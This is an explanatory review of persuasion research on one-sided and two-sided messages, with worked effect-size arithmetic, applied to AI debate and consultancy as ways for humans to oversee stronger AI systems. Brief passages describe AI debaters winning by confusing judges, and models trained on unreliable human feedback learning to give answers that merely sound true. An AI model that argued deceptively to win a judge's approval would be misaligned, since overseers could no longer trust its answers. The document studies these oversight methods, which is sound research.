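# One-Sided and Two-Sided Persuasive Messages, and What They Predict About AI Debate

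## What is being compared: sides, speakers and outcomes

Communication researchers call a persuasive message one-sided if it comes from one source and gives only the arguments for its conclusion. A two-sided message also comes from one source and argues for a conclusion, but it raises opposing arguments too. Experimenters have studied this difference, called sidedness, since the 1940s, when some of the early messages concerned the American war against Japan. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) describes three experiments, with 1,124 participants in all, on how supporters of homeopathy respond to messages that report both the scientific consensus against their belief and isolated findings in its favour.

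It is not obvious whether a writer should mention an objection. Doing so may raise a doubt the reader never had, but leaving it out may look evasive, and the reader may already know the objection or hear it later from someone else.

Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from advanced AI systems, ask the similar-sounding question of whether a person reaches the right answer more often after two AI systems have argued for opposite answers than after one AI system has argued for a single answer. Eighty years of sidedness experiments are limited as evidence on this question because a two-sided message has one author, and the experiments mostly counted how many people came to agree with that author rather than how many were right.

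### One argument in three forms

Suppose a town council plans to add fluoride to the drinking water, and a supporter of the plan writes to the residents. A one-sided letter might run like this:

> The town should add fluoride to its water. Fluoride strengthens tooth enamel, and treated water reaches every child, including those who never see a dentist.

In a refutational two-sided message, the source raises opposing arguments and rebuts them:

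> The town should add fluoride to its water. Fluoride strengthens tooth enamel, and treated water reaches every child, including those who never see a dentist. Opponents object that too much fluoride stains teeth and that people who do not want it cannot avoid it. But the plan keeps the level too low to stain teeth visibly, and anyone who objects can collect free untreated water from the old pumping station.

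In a non-refutational two-sided message, the source mentions the opposing arguments without rebutting them:

> The town should add fluoride to its water. Too much fluoride stains teeth, and people who do not want it cannot easily avoid it. Still, fluoride strengthens tooth enamel, and treated water reaches every child, including those who never see a dentist.

In all three letters, the supporter wants the same thing from the residents. Researchers distinguish the second form from the third because the two affect attitudes differently.

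These definitions depend on what the letter contains. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe argues that researchers should define message types by such intrinsic features rather than by their effects. For example, if a researcher counted a letter as two-sided only when readers found it balanced, the finding that readers see two-sided letters as balanced would be true by definition.

The definitions also don't specify how many objections the writer must raise or how strong they must be. Our supporter chose to raise stains and freedom of choice and left out the cost of the equipment, but both two-sided letters still meet the definition.

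### Debate and consultancy

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that have more knowledge than their supervisors. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, who decides between them. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model.

The proposal addresses a problem that AI researchers call scalable oversight, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, define as supervising AI systems more intelligent than humans. A person can check an AI system's answer about the capital of France but may be unable to check its answer about a drug interaction or a long mathematical proof. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, warn that as models surpass human expertise, their subtle errors, misleading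 arguments and selective use of evidence become harder to detect.

The problem also affects training. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score a model's outputs and the developers train the model to produce outputs that would score well. If the scorers cannot tell true answers from false ones, this method trains the model to give answers that sound true, whether or not they are.

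Debate is supposed to help because each system faces an equally able opponent with a strong incentive to expose its mistakes. This argument assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, an assumption that *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) takes from Irving's group. The argument fails if a debater can win by confusing the judge or dragging out the debate.

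Measuring what the opponent contributes requires a comparison without an opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced one and named it consultancy. One AI system, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong. A judge who sees both possible answers questions the consultant and then decides. Most of the advocates in their study were people, many from a university debating team, who stood in for future AI systems. The researchers gave the consultant the right answer half of the time. They also let the consultant write twice as much per turn as a single debater, so that a judge could read the same amount of argument in either procedure.

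The half-and-half rule puts the two procedures on an equal footing, because a debate always contains one right and one wrong answer. It also makes consultancy a deliberately bad case, which Michael and colleagues describe as a worst-case version of training on human feedback. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a milder comparison. The judge rates an answer that a stronger model has proposed. The consultancy condition has no critic, but it doesn't force any model to defend a false answer.

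*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone who can question a model before deciding whether to accept its answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. But an ordinary chatbot may be right far more than half of the time, unlike the consultant in a consultancy experiment, so the accuracy of judges in these experiments doesn't estimate how often chatbot users end up with correct answers.

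Several teams have since tested debate against consultancy, but their comparison does not clearly pit two-sided messages against one-sided ones, because the instructions let the consultant either ignore the case for the other answer or raise it and rebut it. Carro and colleagues told each debater to point out flaws in the opponent's reasoning and to counter the opponent's critiques. They told the consultant to stay consistent with its assigned statement and to address the judge's questions, and they neither asked it to rebut the other statement nor forbade it to. Rahman and colleagues likewise had their debaters list the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument, while they reminded the consultant that it was important not to concede to the other side. If the judge asks about an opposing point, such as stained teeth, the consultant more or less has to discuss it.

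So the number of speakers and the number of sides can vary separately:

| Arrangement | Speakers | Sides the audience hears | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided message | One | One | Agreement with the conclusion |
| Refutational two-sided message | One | Two, with the opposing arguments rebutted | Agreement with the conclusion |
| Non-refutational two-sided message | One | Two, with the opposing arguments left unanswered | Agreement with the conclusion |
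| Consultancy | One | One or two, depending on what the consultant chooses to say and what the judge asks | Agreement with the assigned answer |
| Debate | Two | Two | Opposed: each debater seeks agreement with its own answer |

A two-sided message and a debate differ in the last column. The supporter who wrote about fluoride chose which objections the residents would read, put them in her own words and decided when she had answered them. In a debate, the opponent makes those choices and can reply in the next round that the answer was inadequate. No one is trying to win for the opposing side in a refutational message, even though it may look like a debate on the page.

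### Agreement, trust and correct answers

Persuasiveness is how far a message moves its audience towards the position it advocates, whether or not that position is true. Credibility is how expert and trustworthy the audience judges the source to be. Accuracy is the share of judgments that match the correct answer, so it is the only one of the three that requires an answer key.

Answers to the question "Should the town add fluoride?" can't be marked right or wrong, because they depend partly on what people value. Persuasion experiments often use similar recommendations, such as to vote for a candidate, buy a product or give blood. To measure accuracy, we need a narrower question, such as whether the plan keeps fluoride below the level at which stains show. According to the refutational letter, it does. Now suppose the town's engineers misread a table and the letter is wrong.

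A resident who had suspected that the level was too high reads the letter and changes her mind. She also concludes that the writer is honest and well informed, because the writer mentioned the stains unprompted. The letter persuaded her and raised the writer's credibility, but she had been right and is now wrong, which this report calls a harmful reversal. If the engineers had read their table correctly, the same letter would have changed her attitude in the same way, and the change would have counted as a gain in accuracy.

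Experimenters who study debate pick questions whose answers they know but the judges do not. Rahman and colleagues used claims about COVID-19 that experts had already checked against scientific articles. Michael and colleagues used comprehension questions about short stories that only the debaters could read.

A little arithmetic shows how far persuasiveness and accuracy can come apart in consultancy. Let R be the share of judges who accept the consultant's answer when it is right, and W the share who accept it when it is wrong. Since the consultant is right half of the time,

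average agreement with the consultant = (R + W) / 2

accuracy = (R + (1 − W)) / 2 = 1/2 + (R − W) / 2.

If judges accept 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, average agreement is 70% and accuracy is 60%. Suppose a more persuasive consultant raises both rates by ten points, to 90% and 70%. Agreement rises to 80%, but accuracy stays at 60% because it depends only on the gap between the two rates. If the consultant instead raises acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones, agreement rises while accuracy falls.

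In a debate, average agreement across the two speakers is always 50%, however eloquent they are, because every judge who sides with one debater sides against the other. Accuracy is the share of debates that the debater with the right answer wins. A style of argument that persuades people better therefore raises accuracy only if it helps the right answer more than the wrong one.

### How to read an effect size

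Persuasion researchers usually report the difference between two messages as an effect size r, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Here, a positive r favours the two-sided message, a negative r favours the one-sided message, and zero means that the two did equally well. Because r measures only the difference between the messages, it will be close to zero if both fluoride letters win over nearly everyone.

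Other researchers prefer d, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. For two groups of equal size, Randolph and Edmondson (2005), in *Using the Binomial Effect Size Display (BESD)*, give the conversion

r = d / √(d² + 4).

For small effects, this makes d about twice r, so r = .08 corresponds to d = 0.16. On a seven-point attitude scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, that is a difference of about a quarter of a point. Doubling r is less accurate for larger effects. For r = .50 it gives d = 1.00, but the correct value is 1.15.

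Most people find both numbers hard to picture. Squaring r gives the proportion of variance that the difference between the messages accounts for, but .08 squared is .0064, which makes the effect look even smaller. Rosenthal and Donald Rubin's *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect* (1982) offers the binomial effect size display, which turns r into two success rates, .50 + r/2 for one group and .50 − r/2 for the other. If "success" means that a reader ends up supporting the fluoride plan, then with r = .08 the two-sided letter succeeds with 54% of readers and the one-sided letter with 46%. The gap of eight percentage points equals r, which Rosenthal (1990) describes as the simple difference in outcome rates between the groups. Randolph and Edmondson recall that d = 0.13 perplexed an audience of programme planners, who understood at once when they saw the percentages.

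Critics of the display rightly point out that its percentages are hypothetical. They show what an equivalent effect would look like if half of all readers received each letter and half of all readers ended up in favour. When opinion is lopsided, the real gap is smaller. If only 10% of the town supports the plan, r = .08 corresponds to roughly 12.4% support in one group and 7.6% in the other, a gap of just under five points. "Success" here means agreement with the letter, so a 54% success rate does not mean 54% accuracy.

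A single experiment can mislead, so researchers pool many of them in a meta-analysis, which yields an average r and two kinds of interval around it. Suppose 50 experiments, each with about 200 readers, compare a two-sided letter with a one-sided one, and the average r is .08. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of that average, is .02. The 95% confidence interval, which gives the plausible range for the average effect, is .08 plus or minus about two standard errors, or .04 to .12. Because this interval excludes zero, we can be fairly sure that two-sided letters do better on average.

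The supporter in our town is writing one letter to one set of residents, and the effect differs from place to place, so the average may not hold for her letter. Suppose the true effects in different studies scatter around the average with a standard deviation of .12. The prediction interval, the range in which we should expect the effect of a new and similar study to fall, has to allow for both this scatter and the uncertainty about the average. The two combine to √(.12² + .02²), or about .12, so the 95% prediction interval runs from −.16 to .32. In the binomial display, the two-sided letter loses by 42% to 58% at the low end and wins by 66% to 34% at the high end.

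Both intervals come from the same 50 experiments. Another 500 would make the confidence interval much narrower but leave the prediction interval almost as wide, because the true effect would still vary as much from town to town. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a quarter of them are below zero, and in those towns the supporter would do better with the one-sided letter. To know whether her town is one of them, she would need to find a moderator, which is a feature of the message, audience or setting that changes the size or direction of the effect.

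## Meta-analyses of attitude change

Researchers have run more than a hundred experiments on whether a persuasive message should mention objections. On average, raising an objection and rebutting it makes a message slightly more persuasive, while raising it and leaving it unanswered makes the message slightly less persuasive. Both effects are too small to predict how the fluoride supporter's own letter will turn out.

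All of these results concern persuasiveness, not accuracy. The experimenters recorded people's beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour after a message.

### Allen's 26 studies

Mike Allen's 1991 *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages* pooled 26 studies with 7,547 participants. To be included in an analysis like this, an experiment must present the same conclusion to two groups, include opposing arguments in only one group's message, and measure how favourable each group is to the conclusion afterwards. The published results must also include enough statistics to calculate the effect size r.

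Allen used the pooled results to test two ideas about why sidedness might matter. One came from the elaboration likelihood model, a theory that the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986. It holds that persuasion depends on how much people think about the issue while taking in a message. Experimenters can estimate this by asking people to list the thoughts they had. According to O'Keefe's *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002), many studies have found that the more people think, the more a message with good evidence and sound reasoning outperforms one with weak evidence and poor reasoning.

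Allen hypothesised from the model that the effect of sidedness would depend on whether the audience already favoured the conclusion. For example, a resident who likes the fluoride plan and thinks hard about a two-sided letter could spend some of that effort on stained teeth, which she may never have considered before. A resident who dislikes the plan will think about stains whichever letter she gets, and the one-sided letter doesn't answer her objection.

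The other idea, the discounting hypothesis, is that people who notice a writer has left out the other side suspect her of bias and give less weight to what she says. A two-sided message gives them less reason for suspicion, so it should persuade better.

Allen's averages were as follows. The last column converts each r into the binomial display from the previous section, with the two-sided message first.

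| Two-sided messages in the comparison | Studies | Participants | Mean r | Success rates, two-sided and one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26 | 7,547 | .041 | 52% and 48% |
| Refutational | 19 | 5,624 | .076 | 53.8% and 46.2% |
| Non-refutational | 6 | 1,819 | −.060 | 47% and 53% |

The two kinds of two-sided message pull in opposite directions, so the overall figure of .041 describes neither. It is positive because about three quarters of the participants were in studies of refutational messages. (The two groups add up to 25 studies and 7,443 people. The remaining study, with 104 people, counts only towards the overall average.)

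Allen estimated that refutational messages are about 20% more effective in practice. The binomial display gives a slightly smaller advantage, and only if we read the figure as a relative gain. Suppose that 1,000 residents receive the one-sided letter and 1,000 receive the refutational one. With r = .076, the one-sided letter persuades 462 residents and the refutational letter persuades 538. That is a relative gain of 16%, but a difference of only 7.6 percentage points. A relative gain of 20% would require an r of about .09, and a gain of 20 percentage points would require an r of .20. A town councillor who hears "20% better" could easily expect the vote to move from 46% to 66%, but the data don't suggest a gain that large.

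### When studies disagree by more than chance

Before relying on an average, Allen had to check whether the studies behind it had measured the same effect. Even if they had, their correlations would differ somewhat because each used a different sample of people. Allen applied the 75% rule, a rule of thumb associated with the psychologists John Hunter and Frank Schmidt. It treats a set of studies as homogeneous if sampling error would produce at least 75% of the variance in their results. Otherwise, the analyst looks for a moderator and splits the set.

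We can work out how the rule would treat a mixture like Allen's. When a correlation is small, the variance due to sampling is close to

1 / (n − 1),

where n is the number of participants in the study. His studies averaged about 290 people, so sampling alone would give their correlations a variance of about .0035, or a standard deviation of about .06. Now suppose that the true effect is .076 in every refutational study and −.060 in every non-refutational one. Mixing them in Allen's proportions adds about .0034 of real variance. Sampling error then accounts for only half of the total, and the mixture fails the rule. An average over such a set hides a real difference between the studies.

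Passing the rule can be weak evidence of homogeneity, because the rule compares real variation with chance variation, which is larger in small studies. If every study had 50 participants, the set could pass even if the true effects had a standard deviation as high as .08. With 1,000 participants per study, the limit would be below .02. Two sets of studies can therefore both count as homogeneous even though the true effects vary four times as much in one set as in the other.

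The non-refutational average also comes from only six studies. If all six had the same true effect, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −.11 to −.01. Variation in the true effects would widen the interval, perhaps enough to include zero.

### Does discounting explain the pattern?

Allen concluded that his results were consistent with the discounting hypothesis but inconsistent with the elaboration likelihood model, because the audience's prior attitude did not make the difference he had derived from that model. However, the results fit the discounting hypothesis less well than he concluded. If people reward a writer for admitting that the other side has arguments, they should reward the supporter who mentions stains without answering the objection, since she is at least as candid as the supporter who mentions stains in order to dismiss them. Yet the non-refutational messages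 did worse than the one-sided ones.

The hypothesis can still hold if we add that an unanswered objection persuades readers toward the other side. A two-sided letter would then make readers trust the writer more, but also teach them, or remind them of, a reason to vote against her. A good rebuttal would remove much of that reason's force without reducing the trust. On this account, the value of the rebuttal in Allen's figures is .076 + .060, or about .14, which is larger than either difference from a one-sided message. We can't calculate the gain in trust from these figures, because both averages combine it with the damage from the objection.

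Another possible explanation, which doesn't involve discounting, is that readers simply add up the reasons on each side. The non-refutational letter gives them a reason against the plan, and the refutational letter gives them a reason to ignore a worry that many of them already had. To decide between these explanations, experimenters need to measure what people think of both the writer and the plan.

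### One experiment with all three messages

Another weakness of the .14 figure is that none of Allen's 26 studies contained all three message types. He could compare refutational with non-refutational messages only indirectly, using separate studies that compared each type with one-sided messages. Those studies also differed in other ways, so if the researchers who tested refutational messages happened to choose easier topics or write better prose, their messages would look more persuasive for reasons unrelated to rebuttal.

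Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990) had already run a direct test of an earlier version of the meta-analysis (Jackson and Allen, 1987). In *Testing a model of message sidedness*, they compared all three message types in three replications. Refutational messages were the most persuasive, followed by one-sided and then non-refutational messages, as the meta-analysis predicted.

Allen and colleagues also used 17 messages. An experimenter who writes one letter of each type about fluoride and finds the refutational letter most persuasive has learned something about those letters, but not necessarily about the types. Perhaps the untreated water from the old pumping station is an unusually good answer to people who object to compulsion, and a rebuttal on another topic would have failed. Recruiting another thousand readers would not help, because they would all read the same rebuttal. Allen and colleagues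 found consistent effects across their messages, so the ordering did not depend on one unusually persuasive message.

This makes it much less likely that the contrast between refutational and non-refutational messages arose by chance from the studies Allen pooled. The confirmation isn't fully independent, since Allen worked on both the prediction and the test.

### O'Keefe's larger collection

In 1993 O'Keefe published a cautionary note about Allen's meta-analysis, and Allen replied the same year. O'Keefe's own meta-analysis, published in 1999, shows how much the choice of studies had mattered. It included 65 studies of non-refutational messages, compared with Allen's six, and 42 studies of refutational messages. The 107 studies had 20,111 participants in total.

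The larger collection left Allen's main finding almost unchanged. In *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, O'Keefe reports an average r of .08 for refutational messages (Allen's was .076) and −.05 for non-refutational messages (Allen's was −.060). In the binomial display, an r of −.05 corresponds to success rates of 47.5% for the two-sided message and 52.5% for the one-sided message.

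The overall average correlation fell from .041 in Allen's collection to −.002 in O'Keefe's, with a 95% confidence interval from −.035 to .030. The difference arises because most of Allen's studies used refutational messages and most of O'Keefe's used non-refutational ones. Weighting O'Keefe's averages for the two types in Allen's proportions gives an overall r of about .05, close to what Allen reported. "Are two-sided messages more persuasive?" is therefore a poor question, because the answer depends on how many researchers happened to study each type.

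O'Keefe used a random-effects method, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study. When analysts instead assume that all studies share one true effect, they give an experiment with 1,000 participants ten times the weight of one with 100, because its sampling variance is one-tenth as large. Under random effects, even a perfect measurement of one study's effect would establish the effect only for that study, so the analyst adds the real variance between studies to each study's sampling variance before weighting. With roughly the amount of real variance in O'Keefe's collection, the large experiment gets less than one and a half times the weight of the small one.

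The random-effects method also gives a more realistic margin of error. Its confidence interval extends about .033 on each side of the average, compared with about .014 if all 20,111 participants had contributed to measuring a single effect.

O'Keefe found that the persuasiveness of two-sided messages, compared with one-sided messages, depended on whether they were refutational and whether they were consumer advertisements. The results for each kind were as follows.

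| Topic | Refutational two-sided message | Non-refutational two-sided message |
|---|---|---|
| Other than advertising | Significantly more persuasive | Significantly less persuasive |
| Advertising | No significant difference, but few studies | No significant difference |

Rebuttal thus has a reliable advantage on topics such as health or public policy, the category that includes the fluoride letters. Its advantage in advertising is less certain. The finding of no significant difference there comes from a handful of studies and is compatible with an advantage as large as the one on other topics. O'Keefe also found that non-refutational advertisements raised credibility without raising persuasiveness. This is a problem for the discounting hypothesis, which holds that two-sided messages persuade by increasing trust.

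People who cite this literature often drop the distinction between refutational and non-refutational two-sided messages. *Impact of Refutational Two-Sided Messages on Attitudes Toward Novel Vaccines* (Okuno, Arai and colleagues, 2022) opens with the statement that messages giving both the risks and the benefits are more effective than messages giving only the benefits. On topics other than advertising, O'Keefe found that messages that mention the risks without answering them are less effective than one-sided messages. The experiment by Okuno and colleagues was more careful than their opening, and tested one-sided, refutational and non-refutational messages separately for two kinds of influenza vaccine and a vaccine against an unnamed severe disease.

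### Is it good tactics to argue well?

Theorists of argument have proposed rules for reasonable discussion. The rules of one school, pragma-dialectics, include a duty to defend one's position when someone challenges it. In *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, O'Keefe compared such rules with experimental results, including the average of .08, and found little sign that following them makes speakers less persuasive. Speakers who answered objections were more persuasive than speakers who ignored them. So were speakers who stated their conclusion openly (r of about .10 across 17 studies), named their sources (.07 across 13) and spelled out the steps of their argument (.14 across 18).

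*Mentioning and then refuting an anticipated counterargument* (2010), a doctoral thesis in pragma-dialectics from the University of Amsterdam, reaches the same conclusion about rebuttal. It argues that a writer who cannot hear the audience's objections should anticipate one and refute it, and it reports that ordinary people judged such messages more persuasive than messages with only supporting arguments. These judgments are weaker evidence than a measured difference in attitude, because messages that people find persuasive do not always change their minds.

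A link between arguing well and persuading people would be only partly encouraging for AI debate, because the rules for arguing well govern conduct. A speaker can follow them and still be wrong, like the supporter whose engineers misread their table.

O'Keefe did find one practice, encouraging the audience to scrutinize arguments closely, that could work against some speakers. Scrutiny increases the advantage of strong arguments, so a persuader with weak ones has a reason to discourage it. If true answers usually come with better arguments, scrutiny should also help judges of AI debates. But the experiments he reviewed varied the quality of the evidence and reasoning, and a false claim can have impressive evidence behind it.

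### From the average to the next message

The average effect of sidedness across O'Keefe's 107 studies is almost exactly zero, and is known to within a few hundredths, but the effect in a particular case, such as the fluoride supporter's letter, could be large in either direction. The 95% prediction interval runs from −.277 to .273. At the low end, the two-sided message has a success rate of about 36% and the one-sided message about 64%. At the high end, the percentages are reversed.

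Some of that spread comes from mixing refutational with non-refutational messages, so she could hope for a much narrower range once she has decided to include a rebuttal. A rough calculation shows how far this helps. A prediction interval of this width implies that true effects vary with a standard deviation of about .14, which is a variance of about .019. The difference of .13 between O'Keefe's two averages, with 42 studies on one side and 65 on the other, produces a variance of about

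(42/107) × (65/107) × .13² = .004.

So whether the author rebuts the objection accounts for only about a fifth of the real variation. Removing that fifth reduces the standard deviation from .14 to about .12, the same as in the previous section's imaginary fluoride experiments.

If the effects in each group follow a bell curve around the group's average, with the same spread in both, a refutational message does worse than a one-sided message in about a quarter of cases. A non-refutational message does worse than a one-sided message on average, but better in about a third of cases. An adviser who always recommends a rebuttal will be right more often than wrong, and the small gains should add up over many campaigns. With no other information, the supporter should add the rebuttal too, but she has only one campaign, and the one-sided letter could still have won more votes.

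More studies of the same kind would estimate the average more precisely without narrowing this spread much, so researchers usually look for more moderators. O'Keefe tried the two that textbooks mention most often, the audience's initial position and its education, and neither seemed to have a substantial influence. Combining moderators has not solved the problem either. Among 214 combinations of two moderators for various kinds of message, 211 have prediction intervals that include both positive and negative effects. Sidedness contributed 28 of the 214, so at least 25 of its combinations don't establish which message will do better. The moderators in these analyses are mostly features that are easy to code from a published study, such as the medium or the topic. Subtler ones, such as how well the rebuttal answers people's actual worry, might predict the effect better, but they would be hard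 to code from a journal article.

Meta-analysts have pooled experiments on at least 30 choices in designing a message, including humour, vividness and the amount of evidence, in 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants. The median of the 30 average effects is r = .10. Sidedness has the smallest average, but its prediction interval is about as wide as the median one. Of the 30 intervals, 28 include zero. The exceptions are giving more evidence (.04 to .40) and a sales technique in which the seller says something odd and immediately offers a reason to buy (.23 to .35).

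Even these modest averages may be too high. If researchers are less likely to publish experiments in which the two messages did equally well, the studies available to meta-analysts will exaggerate the difference.

### Newer studies and false beliefs

A search of six databases up to November 2019 found no meta-analysis of sidedness with usable data that was larger than O'Keefe's. Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis is newer but covers only advertising, so it cannot be used to update the averages for other topics.

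More recent work has studied how to correct misinformation. *Using two-sided messages to combat misinformation* (2025) suggests that messages that acknowledge both sides while arguing for one may make people more open to a correction. Experiments so far have had mixed results. According to *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, refutational messages can work well when they acknowledge what the audience believes before rebutting it. But in studies of e-cigarettes and HPV vaccination, which message worked better seemed to depend on people's experience, their involvement with the topic and the format of the correction. We should expect this variation from an effect with a wide prediction interval, and it gives no reason to replace O'Keefe's averages.

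Experiments on corrections come closer to measuring accuracy than most persuasion research, because the researchers pick a conclusion they have good reason to think is true. A reader who moves towards the message also moves towards the right answer. In the previous section's terms, these experiments estimate R, the acceptance of right answers, but not W, the acceptance of wrong ones.

To estimate W, an experimenter would also have to write refutational messages for the misinformation. The seller of a fake cure can admit that doctors reject it, say that those doctors have never tried it, and look more open-minded than a seller who doesn't mention doctors. If this helps the seller as much as a refutational correction helps the health service, R and W rise by the same amount and accuracy doesn't change.

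## Effects on credibility, and the case of advertising

A seller who admits that doctors reject his cure may seem honest even to people who don't buy it. Many experimenters therefore measure how credible people find the source as well as how much the message persuades them, but they don't measure whether the source deserves that trust.

This table adds the credibility results from O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis to its persuasiveness results, which were given earlier. Both sets of results compare two-sided messages with one-sided ones.

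| Two-sided message | Credibility | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Refutational, other topics | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |
| Non-refutational, other topics | No significant difference | Significantly lower |
| Refutational, advertising | No significant difference, but few studies | No significant difference, but few studies |
| Non-refutational, advertising | Significantly higher | No significant difference |

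In both non-refutational rows, the effect on the source's credibility is more favorable than the effect on persuasion, so credibility ratings seem to understate how much the objection weakens the argument. Only advertisers seem to gain trust by mentioning an objection without refuting it.

### Why an admission earns trust

The usual explanation comes from attribution theory, which concerns how people infer the causes of others' behavior. The psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that people give less weight to one possible cause of an event when they can see another, a rule he called the discounting principle. Hernandez, Costa Filho and Strano (2022), in *When transparency pays off*, illustrate it with a car. If someone praises a car, the likely reason is that the car is good. If we then learn that the speaker is trying to sell it, that also explains the praise, so the praise tells us less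 about the car. But a wish to sell doesn't explain why the seller would mention a noisy gearbox, so the buyer concludes that the seller is reporting what he knows and more readily believes his other claims.

A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a pair of boots has two features that matter, warmth and durability, and each is equally likely to be good or bad. Half of all advertisers are candid and report the truth about both. The other half praise everything. An advert that praises both features comes from a candid advertiser only if both happen to be good, which is true a quarter of the time, whereas a boastful advertiser always runs it. The probability that the advertiser is candid is then

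(1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/5.

The buyer should put the chance that the boots are warm at 60%, barely above the 50% she started with. If the advert instead says that the boots are warm but wear out quickly, only a candid advertiser could have written it. She should then be certain that the advertiser is candid and that the boots are warm, whereas the one-sided advert left those chances at 20% and 60%.

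The result depends on the advertiser being free to choose whether to disclose the drawback. *The impact of refutation on credibility*, by Cornelis and colleagues, cites Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of advertising for the point that a marketer who discloses a drawback because the law requires it, as with health warnings on cigarette adverts, seems less credible than one who volunteers it. In the boots example, if the law makes every advertiser disclose poor durability, candid and boastful advertisers both print the warning. Among adverts that praise the boots' warmth, the chance that the advertiser is candid is then one-third whether or not the reader takes the warning into account, so the warning is no evidence of candour.

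Expectations may also explain why the bare admission worked in advertising but not elsewhere. In a 2020 survey cited by Hernandez and colleagues, only 38% of consumers trusted advertising, so an advert that mentions a flaw stands out. But readers of a leaflet on a public controversy already know that both sides have arguments. Allen suggested that on such topics people think a two-sided message only acknowledges the obvious, and give the writer little credit for it.

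Crowley and Hoyer (1994), in *An Integrative Framework for Understanding Two-Sided Persuasion*, thought that attribution was only a partial explanation. To explain why earlier experiments had disagreed, they added two ideas. The first is optimal arousal, the theory that people enjoy moderate novelty more than either complete familiarity or extreme strangeness. The second is attitude toward the ad, which matters because people who like an advert often come to like the brand. An advert that mentions one flaw is mildly surprising and may hold the reader's attention, but a list of nothing but flaws just seems odd. On this account, the benefit should first rise with the amount of negative information and then fall.

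Their framework also covers where to put the flaw and which flaw to choose. A flaw near the start can make readers believe what follows, but it may also be their first impression of the product. Some flaws support the main claim because they imply a strength. If a maker admits that its coat is heavy, readers can infer that it is probably warm, but they learn nothing good about the coat from an admission that the zip breaks.

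Some evidence counts against the arousal idea. *Immediate and Delayed Effects of Message Sidedness* reports that people find the source of a two-sided message more credible but tend to like the message itself less. If mild surprise made two-sided adverts enjoyable, we would expect people to like them more. A moderate amount of negative information could still work best, but for a different reason.

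### How trust can rise without sales

The boots example shows what that reason could be. After the advert that praises both features, the buyer expects 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 good features. After the candid advert, she is sure of exactly one, so she thinks slightly less of the boots even though she trusts the advertiser completely.

Whether the admission makes her more willing to buy them depends on how much the flaw matters to her. Suppose she values warmth at three points and durability at one. They are then worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points to her after the boastful advert and 3 after the candid one, so the admission makes her more willing to buy. If she values durability at three points and warmth at one, they are worth only 1 point after the candid advert, compared with 2.4 after the boastful one, and the advertiser loses a sale by admitting the flaw. An advertiser should therefore admit to a flaw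 that buyers care little about.

The same reasoning implies that admitting flaws makes an ad more persuasive at first, then less persuasive as the number of flaws grows. In this example, a single admission proves the advertiser is candid, so another one can't increase trust and only removes a reason to buy. Real buyers probably need more convincing, so the best number might be two or three.

Eisend called this combination the joint effect of source credibility and negativity of information in the title of a 2010 paper. He had already tested several explanations against each other in *Understanding two‐sided persuasion* (Eisend, 2007). He averaged the correlations that earlier experiments had found among variables such as sidedness, credibility and attitude, then checked how well each theory's chain of causes reproduced them. The simple model from attribution theory held up well across studies.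 Adding ways in which people process a message with little effort could improve all the other models, including Crowley and Hoyer's framework. Readers seem to respond to the quality of a two-sided advert's arguments when they think hard about it, and to the number of arguments when they don't.

In such a model, a message can gain trust without becoming more persuasive. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that sidedness correlates .20 with credibility, and credibility affects attitude with a strength of .40. The path through credibility then contributes .20 × .40 = .08 to attitude. If attitudes still don't change, some other path must contribute −.08, and the admitted flaw is the obvious candidate.

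The evidence is weakest for the step from credibility to attitude. Experimenters randomize who sees the two-sided advert, but not who finds the advertiser honest. Someone who likes the boots for other reasons may rate the advertiser more generously, which would produce a correlation between credibility and attitude even if credibility had no effect on attitudes.

Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis agrees with O'Keefe that two-sided adverts are more credible, but it has a separate statistical problem. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, left it out of their review because it counted several effect sizes from the same participants, as when one group answers two attitude questions. Suppose every experiment contributes three measures whose errors correlate at .80. Averaging the three reduces the sampling variance by only 13%, but an analyst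 who treats them as independent experiments would calculate a 67% reduction. The correct confidence interval would be about 1.6 times as wide as the one the analyst reports. Eisend's average may therefore be less certain than it looks, though this doesn't make it wrong.

### When trust changes attitudes

To find out whether trust itself changes attitudes, experimenters have to vary it while keeping the message the same. They can tell some people that the message comes from a credible source and others that it comes from one they have little reason to believe. *The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) pooled experiments of this kind from 18 reports. It included only experiments that measured attitudes at least twice after the message, so that it could show whether the effect lasted. With one outlier removed, the analysis covered 53 datasets from 4,502 people.

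They asked whether credibility matters more to people who have no opinion yet. They classified experiments by topic, treating an advert for a fictitious product or a message about a dispute in an unfamiliar country as forming a new attitude, and a message about abortion or gun control as changing an old one. They also estimated how much participants knew about the subject. The table gives the difference in attitude (d) between messages from credible and non-credible sources, both immediately after the message and at the later measurement, which was about two weeks afterwards on average.

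| Audience | Sets of data | Immediate d | Later d |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 16 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No prior attitude, high knowledge | 8 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
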